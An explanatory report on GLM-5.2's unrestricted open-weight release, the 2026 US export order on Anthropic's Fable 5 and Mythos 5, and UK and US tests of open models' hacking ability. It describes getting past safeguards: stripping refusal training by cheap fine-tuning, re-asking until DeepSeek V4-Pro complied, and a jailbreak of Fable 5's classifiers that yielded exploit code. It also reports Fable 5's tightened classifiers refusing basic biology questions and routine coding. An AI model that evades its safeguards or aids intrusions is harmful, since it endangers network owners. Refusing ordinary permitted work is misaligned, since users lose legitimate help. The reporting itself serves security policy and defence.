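# Open-weight release of cyber-capable frontier models with no regional restrictions

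## What does it mean to release a model's weights with no regional limits?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model as files that anyone can download, run and change. The usual alternative is to keep the files private and sell access over the internet. Companies that build large language models do both. The choice now affects security because some of these models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Publishing such a model gives that ability both to people who protect networks and to people who break into them.

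Much of the recent debate concerns GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model that the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. In the same month, the United States cut off foreign access to two closed models from the American company Anthropic. The model card (the documentation that accompanies the files), *GLM-5.2-FP8*, advertises "An MIT open-source license — no regional limits, technical access without borders". This describes the licence accurately, but other laws may still prohibit someone from using the model for a particular purpose, and they may not have a machine large enough to run it.

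### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A language model is a program that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using a huge set of stored numbers called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. The developer sets the weights through training, in which the model makes predictions on enormous amounts of text and each error changes the weights slightly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, stresses how much money and computing training takes. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without having to repeat that spending.

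The downloader can then run the model in private, build it into a product, or pass copies on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples to change its behaviour, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds two attractions for ordinary users: no data goes back to the developer, and the developer cannot alter or retire the version they depend on. The user of a closed model has no copy of the weights, and instead sends requests to the developer's service and gets answers back for as long as the developer allows it.

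"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Open-source software comes with code that others can read, change and build for themselves. A model has more parts than a program, and Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or some of the code, so nobody else could rebuild the model from scratch. An open-source licence on the weights does not supply the missing parts. These omissions matter less for security than for science, because the weights and ordinary software to run them are enough to use and retrain the model.

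### What the licence permits

Mitchell explains in *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016) that the name "MIT licence" covers a family of near-identical forms derived from wording that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used for its own releases. The standard text, which SPDX's *MIT License* reproduces in a public catalogue of software licences, gives "any person obtaining a copy" permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the work. Every copy or substantial portion must include the copyright notice and the permission itself. The author offers no warranty and accepts no liability.

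The MIT licence does not mention countries, the size of the user's business, or purposes of use, including hacking. It grants permission to "any person", so "no regional limits" is true of every program published under it and is not a special clause that Z.ai added.

Other developers publish weights on narrower terms. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to create malicious code or computer viruses with the model, and not to remove its safety measures. Tencent's (2025) licence for its image model HunyuanImage 3.0 also forbids malware and military use, and it excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Any use there is unlicensed, including use of the pictures that the model produces. Meta withholds the rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. However, its *Troubleshooting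 & FAQ* explains that an EU resident who works for a company outside the EU may use them for the job but not for private purposes.

A third kind of restriction concerns money. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model under a licence that begins much like the MIT text but requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to models and have revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months. Willison (2026) notes that the company's licence a year earlier required only a visible credit from large firms. Z.ai has moved slightly in the same direction. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by noze on an Italian site, reports that the successor to GLM-5.2 has near-MIT terms with one added clause that applies above 10 billion dollars. Such terms are aimed at competitors and large customers. Moonshot's payment and credit clauses exempt purely internal use, so they would not apply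 to a gang that kept the model to itself.

Stricter licences bind companies that have lawyers and something to lose. They are much weaker against someone who already intends to commit a crime, because the developer has little means of noticing violations. Meta says it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a Llama model once someone has downloaded it. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Whether a licence is permissive or restrictive therefore matters much more to a European business choosing a supplier than to an attacker.

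### What the law permits and what hardware allows

A licence is a permission from the rights holder, so it cannot override anyone else's rights or the criminal law. In Britain, for example, unauthorised access to a computer is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act whatever program the intruder used, and the words "any person" in Z.ai's licence are no defence. Export law may also restrict who can supply a model to whom, although it is hard to apply to public files.

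Developers sometimes restrict a licence by region for legal reasons. MiniMax, also a Chinese company, excludes the EU, the UK, South Korea and the United States from the standard licence for the weights of its video model H3, yet it sells access to the same model in all four places. MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the exclusions to unsettled regulation of AI video and a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. The company can apply content controls and comply with local rules on its own servers, but not on other people's machines. People in the excluded places may apply for a formal licence. The files are on a public website, where one commenter observed that nothing stops a download and that only companies will comply.

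Hardware also severely limits who can run GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, puts the published files at 753 billion parameters (here meaning weights), while Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5*, gives 744 billion. Z.ai offers one version that stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, and needs about 1.5 terabytes, and another that uses 8 bits and needs about 750 gigabytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold roughly 2 per cent of the smaller version. Storing each weight in 4 bits, which usually reduces quality somewhat, would still require around 375 gigabytes.

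GLM-5.2's design greatly reduces the calculation needed to run it, but does little to reduce the memory needed. The model is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, and each small piece of text passes through only eight of them, plus one that is always in use. Each step therefore uses only about 40 billion weights. But the next piece of text may need other blocks, so a machine must keep nearly all of them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. The systems that Dell lists as compatible with *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the smaller version, are servers built around data-centre chips from Nvidia and AMD.

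Governments, universities, hosting firms and large or well-funded companies can therefore run GLM-5.2 on their own, and so could a rich criminal group. Nearly everyone else would rent, either by hiring a suitable server by the hour and loading the weights onto it, or by paying a host that already runs the model and charges by the token (a fragment of a word). AISI estimated that one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about 46 dollars at advertised prices.

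Renting the model from a host brings back some of the rules that the MIT licence leaves out. NVIDIA, for instance, offers a trial of GLM-5.2 under its own terms of service and lists the MIT licence as additional information. A host can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, but only for its own customers, and a customer who dislikes the rules can rent the same model from another host. Hugging Face, the website where most open-weight models appear, has shown download counts of 2.73 million and 1.69 million for the two versions on its *GLM-5.2* page. Those figures are a poor guide to how many people run the model themselves, since one organisation's machines may download the files many times.

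### From flaw to patch

Suppose a library uses a catalogue program. Its programmer reserved memory for book titles of up to 100 characters but forgot to make the program check their length. A 300-character title spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program stores what to do next, and the program crashes. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could abuse. While the program's maintainers do not know about it, it is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. Flaws can remain zero-days for decades. According to SemiAnalysis, the oldest flaw that Z.ai reports finding with GLM-5.3 dates from 1981.

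So far the flaw only crashes the library's program. An attacker might work out how to write an overlong title that makes the program run instructions hidden in it instead of stopping. A catalogue file that does this is an exploit. It gives the attacker arbitrary code execution, which means they can run commands of their choosing on the library's computer and can perhaps read or delete whatever the librarian can. Finding the flaw and turning it into an exploit are separate skills, and tests of AI models measure them separately. According to SemiAnalysis, CyberGym tests whether a model can confirm a flaw by triggering the fault, which here would be the crash, while ExploitBench tests whether it can produce a working exploit.

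Now suppose a researcher finds the missing check first and tells the maintainers. They add a line that rejects any title over 100 characters and send out this correction, called a patch, as an update. Libraries that install it are safe from this exploit, but those that delay may be in more danger than before, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one and use the added line to locate the flaw.

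The researcher and the attacker do much the same work until the researcher reports the flaw to the maintainers. Both read the code, suspect the missing check and make the program crash. The researcher may even need a working exploit to show that the flaw is serious or to test that the patch stops it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open weights, says that advanced offensive capabilities in a model can also help secure systems, and that defenders need such models to imitate realistic attackers in exercises. The researcher and the attacker differ in whether they have permission and in what they do with the result. A request to a model often contains neither fact, so a rule against all exploit-writing also blocks the researcher.

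### Which safeguards survive publication

The developer of a closed model can add safeguards at several points, from choosing training material to cancelling a user's account. Most of the later safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model.

| Safeguard | How it works in a closed model | Does it survive publication of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer leaves hacking material out of training | Yes, though others can train the model further |
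| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | At first; a downloader can often train it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate programs block suspicious text | No, unless a host runs its own |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse | No, except by a host on its own service |
| Vetted access and account bans | The developer decides who may use the model | No |
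| Repairs to safeguards | The developer changes the service for everyone | Only in new versions; old copies remain |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | No |
| Terms of use | The developer can cut off a user who breaks them | On paper; enforcement is difficult |

Refusal training is the safeguard most likely to mislead a newcomer, because a newly downloaded model may still refuse a request and so look protected. NTIA cites work from 2023 in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Sometimes users can get past refusals without changing the model. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused a security task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened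 a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

Closed models can also be misused. People get around their safeguards with carefully worded prompts, which is called jailbreaking, and customers can do the same through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. According to NTIA, developers of closed models have the advantage of being able to respond, for example by screening the data that users send. If Z.ai learned of a dangerous use of GLM-5.2, it could publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but the copies from June would still work as before.

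## How did the open release of GLM-5.2 follow the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the next day and published its weights on 16 June. Z.ai's founder presented the launch as a reply to the American order. Z.ai would probably have published the model that month anyway, and the order seems to have changed little beyond the announcement date and the model's advertising.

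| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected partners | Not yet launched |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet launched |
| 13 June | No customers | No customers | Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service |
| 16 June | No customers | No customers | Anyone with the hardware or a host |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Anyone with the hardware or a host |
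| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations | Anyone with the hardware or a host |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model's ability to find vulnerabilities made wider distribution too risky. The recipients were supposed to find and patch flaws in important systems before anyone else exploited them. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that by early June about 200 firms had access through an invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

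On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

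Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". Because of this margin, a small gap in the classifiers will usually allow only harmless behaviour that Anthropic had blocked out of caution. The dispute that followed was largely about whether one reported gap allowed only such behaviour.

### The order and Anthropic's reply

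Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In the letter, a copy of which Bloomberg obtained, Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person lived, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The restriction therefore applied even to foreigners living in the US and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

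*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence. Lawyers disagree about whether the underlying rules cover a model's answers sent over the internet.

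Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the order a "misunderstanding". It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration involving a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that the government was applying an impossible standard, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Recalling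 a product over a narrow jailbreak would, in its view, stop all new releases by leading developers. It added that testers had not found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

The first statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged only on 30 June. By then Anthropic had repeated the work with other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. If these tests are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not already get from other models.

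Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The tests also don't show whether other people could have used the same method to get more dangerous help from Fable 5, a possibility that might reasonably have worried the government. A weaker model can match what the researchers obtained without matching everything they might have obtained. Anthropic answers that the method reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

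### What the government has said

The government explained much less. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, although he cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. His department declined to comment. Later in June, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's version, which was that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

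At a congressional hearing in July, members questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the order. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

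Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said that it did not need their review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally examine export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval.

Neither Lutnick's letter nor Kessler's reported answers identify anything Fable 5 would have done for an attacker that other public models would not. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extremely strong. This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness. But the government has not publicly answered the detailed technical account that Anthropic published.

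### Z.ai's announcement and the weights

On Saturday 13 June, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, posted a statement on X declaring GLM-5.2 "Fully Open" and arguing that the most advanced AI should belong to everyone. A discussion thread posted by aloknnikhil reproduces the statement. Tang described the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" as "deeply regrettable" and complained that someone had cut off access "for non-technical reasons". He promised "radical openness" in response to "external blockades and restrictions", but did not name Anthropic or the United States.

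Tang's description of the order was at least incomplete. The ban was political because it was based on nationality, but a technical finding about Fable 5's safeguards had prompted it.

He also wrote that subscribers would get the model "at 5:21—at this special moment". GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026) gives the time as 17:21 in Beijing. Anthropic had received Lutnick's letter at 17:21 in Washington, which is twelve hours behind Beijing in summer, so Z.ai opened access exactly twelve hours after the letter arrived. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) concludes that this was no coincidence, and Tang's wording strongly supports that conclusion.

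But calling the model "fully open" was premature. On 13 June only subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan, Z.ai's service for programmers, could use it, and it ran on Z.ai's servers. The next day The Context found no weights, model card or published test results. In those first days subscribers depended on Z.ai for access, much as Fable 5's customers had depended on Anthropic.

This gap explains why accounts of the release disagree about its date. Graylin and Rosenwasser place the MIT-licensed release on 13 June. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) separates the two steps and dates the weights to 16 June, as does CAISI (2026). SemiAnalysis's profile of *GLM-5.2* confirms the later date, recording that Z.ai created the Hugging Face repository on 16 June. The model card there promised "no regional limits", a clear allusion to the US order that had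 sorted users by nationality four days earlier. But GLM-5.2 was no substitute for Mythos 5 in security work, since CAISI judged its cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

### Did the release answer the order?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the release of GLM-5.2 followed from the US order. They list it with models announced in Brazil and Japan around the same time, and write that "None of this was coincidence." Tang's statement, the choice of 5:21 and the fact that it was a Saturday support their view of the announcement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) that developers rarely launch models on a Saturday and usually have an odd reason when they do.

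Lambert thinks Z.ai had a slightly different motive and wanted to benefit from the impression that Anthropic opposed open science. Fable 5 had angered AI researchers even before the order, because Anthropic had quietly made it less helpful for building powerful AI models.

The missing test results are weaker evidence than they seem for one commenter's guess, in the thread, that Z.ai had planned to launch a week later and rushed to exploit the news. Z.ai normally launched without test results. It released the previous version, GLM-5.1, in March with just two lines of release notes and no blog post, according to Sharma (2026), in *GLM 5.1*.

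There is stronger evidence that Z.ai had already planned the release itself. Training a model of this size takes much longer than twelve hours. 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions that Z.ai had opened a trial to some coding subscribers about two days before the launch. The trial therefore began before the order, which arrived early on 13 June, Beijing time.

The licence and the two-step release also followed Z.ai's earlier practice. The company had published GLM-5 under the MIT licence in February. On 20 March, a senior employee promised open weights for GLM-5.1. According to Build Fast with AI, paid API access to that model began on 27 March and the weights followed on 7 April. It was therefore predictable that GLM-5.2 would appear first as a paid service and soon afterwards as a free download with no regional limits.

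Z.ai may have brought its launch forward by a few days, but it has not published a previously planned date to compare. The order does not appear to have led Z.ai to open a model it would otherwise have kept closed. Blaming Washington for the existence of a free, cyber-capable Chinese model would therefore require evidence from before June, and there is even less evidence that a gentler policy towards Anthropic would have prevented the release.

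Z.ai also had commercial reasons to link its product to the ban. It sells subscriptions and access to its own servers, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* lists the model's price as $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5. On 22 June the shares rose as much as 42 per cent during the day, taking the company's value past HK$1 trillion (about US$128 billion). The model's quality and price must account for some of that rise, and the ban on its strongest rival probably helped. Tang also had his own grievance, since the United States had put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025 and cut it off from Nvidia's best chips.

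### How access to the Anthropic models returned

Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. This sequence makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted Anthropic's filters. On the same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

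On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes his post on X, which said that officials had examined and approved Fable 5 together with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government". "Alignment" seems to mean agreement between officials, which Kessler's department had not formally sought before issuing the order.

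The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The company itself lists four:

- It will give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
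- It will work with other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology. Anthropic said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests more accurately.

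Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and soon afterwards through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations. Exporting it no longer required a licence, but when the controls ended, Anthropic had restored access only for a set of US organisations. The company was still discussing with the government when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could regain access.

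## How well can open-weight models find and exploit vulnerabilities?

The best open-weight models can sometimes attack a small simulated company network from start to finish without human help. In most of the tests that Britain's AISI has published, they perform about as well as the strongest closed models did four to seven months earlier. One of them looked much weaker in July 2026, when British and American government testers asked it to turn known browser flaws into full exploits. Open-weight models' ability to find unknown flaws is harder to judge because researchers have few good tests of it.

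### What each kind of test measures

Many tests give the model one small task at a time, often a "capture the flag" puzzle in which it must break into a system and read a secret piece of text. AISI has 96 narrow tasks, covering skills such as attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually need ten or more years of it. Testers can run narrow tasks in large numbers, so the averages are fairly stable. But the model doesn't have to choose the problem, so it could do well on these tasks and still fail at an attack that lasts for hours and requires it to decide what to try next.

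In exploit-development tests, which examine one skill more deeply, testers give the model a description of a real vulnerability and ask it to build an attack. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a model earns credit for up to 16 capabilities that it gains over the program. In the earlier example of the library's catalogue, crashing the program with an overlong title would earn a little credit, reading and overwriting memory at will would earn more, and arbitrary code execution would earn the full 16. A model can therefore get a respectable score without taking control of the program.

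ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw, because the model is given a description of it. It also leaves out most of what an intruder does after exploiting the flaw. Code run through a successful V8 exploit is still confined to the browser's sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would normally need another flaw to get out.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can put a whole attack together. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* says that ranges should closely resemble the systems of interest and measure effects other than finding a hidden flag. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

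The steps begin with surveying the network and attacking a website, and according to TechInformed they continue with stealing passwords and moving between machines, and end with copying out data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has probably done much less than half of the work. The model also starts inside the range's network, and nobody tries to stop it. When a model stalls, testers cannot easily tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

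None of these tests isolates the search for unknown flaws. In June Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that could still distinguish between the best models. Records of real flaws are difficult to interpret. In May, shortly after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, 21 large organisations had 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities on record than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits to run the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

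Some evidence suggests that open models are closer to the leading models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence by itself, because recognising a flaw that has already been publicised may be much easier than searching a large program for it. But Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability, and raised four false alarms, when it searched curl, a heavily checked networking program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious, which matters a great deal when people have to check every report.

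### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. It used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so it could include results from older models. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

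Both open models did worse on The Last Ones, where AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the leaders in cyber skill.

AISI summarises these results as a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's gap on the cyber range. If V4-Pro trails a model that was already behind the leaders seven months earlier, its gap there must be longer than seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them.

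The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 completed about 11 of the 32 steps on average. AISI also made a fairer cost comparison, using narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

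### Kimi K3 and the browser exploits

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes had tested it by 23 July. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), puts Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. The report does not name those models, but Shen (2026) gives their average ExploitBench score in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

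| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which is about five of the 16 capabilities if each counts equally. The zero in the next row matters more to an attacker, because it means Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing, though it could trigger the flaws and gain some influence over the program. The strongest closed models ran code of their choosing on about half of the tasks.

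Yet Kimi K3 completed one full attack on The Last Ones. The two results are compatible because an intruder in a weakly defended company network can often use stolen passwords and poorly protected websites, without needing a new exploit for a carefully built browser. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

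The institutes call their assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill uses only ExploitBench. Their estimates for other models draw on many more tasks and have narrower margins of error. On the institutes' scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to about 91 per cent.

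By October an open-weight model had produced complete browser exploits under easier conditions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. It built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. The experiment does not show that GLM-5.3 would beat Kimi K3's zero on ExploitBench, because a published fix shows where the flaw is and Firefox doesn't use V8. But it does make that zero a poor guide to what open models could do by the end of the year.

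### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

By December AISI had built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI used three new ranges to compare Moonshot's October model with the Anthropic model that Washington had restricted in June. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models had the same hacking tools and no internet connection, and that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot offered it.

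| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small network with antivirus on every machine, weak login methods disabled and signed traffic | 3 of 10 complete; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 complete; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no password; one exposed website is vulnerable, and the machines have current patches | 1 of 10 complete | None complete; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
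| Zero Energy | AISI planted no route in, and its security review found none | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi's lead of three successes to two on Doing Life is as close to a tie as five successes allow, so the table does not show that Kimi is better. If the two models were equally good, five successes would split three to two, in one direction or the other, about 70 per cent of the time.

Kimi's three successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for its true success rate, and Mythos 5's two in ten give one of about 3 to 56 per cent. If the true rates were 30 and 20 per cent, AISI would need nearly 300 attempts with each model to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. One model could still be considerably better than the other without ten attempts revealing it, although their similar average number of steps makes a very large difference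 less likely.

Small samples are enough to detect a large difference. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the best closed model in seven of ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

AISI reported a much larger difference on Zero Energy. A week before the Kimi results, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which both of these closed OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Kimi's success rate must be far below that of the Astra models, but its 12 failures do not prove that the rate is zero, since a model with a one-in-ten chance would fail 12 times in a row about 28 per cent of the time. Mythos 5 was the leading closed model in June, but newer closed models had already surpassed it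 by the time Kimi matched it on ranges.

Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Anyone repeating the attack with Mythos 5 would have to get access to it and get past its safeguards. This difference could matter more to an attacker than one success in ten.

### What an attack costs

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. An attacker also has to pay for the failed runs. If those cost the same, a 30 per cent success rate gives an expected cost per success of $42 divided by 0.3, or $140. On Doing Life Advanced, with one success in ten, it would be $420. Failures may well cost more than successes, since a model that fails can run until it uses its whole budget of 200 million tokens.

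These are also prices for using the model on someone else's servers. Data Governance Signal confirms in *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* that the $42 covers access through an API. An attacker who wanted to avoid a host's monitoring would need their own machines. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the same model. Running it privately therefore has a high fixed cost, which a group could spread over many attacks but which would put off someone planning only one.

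Even $420 is little compared with the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time, which is what AISI estimates the older and less protected Last Ones would take. The Astra results suggest that attacks need not become much more expensive as models get stronger. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

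### How testers turn scores into months

Testers calculate the open-closed gap by finding a closed model that did about as well as an open one and counting the time between their releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 136 days later, on 23 October, a gap of about four and a half months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

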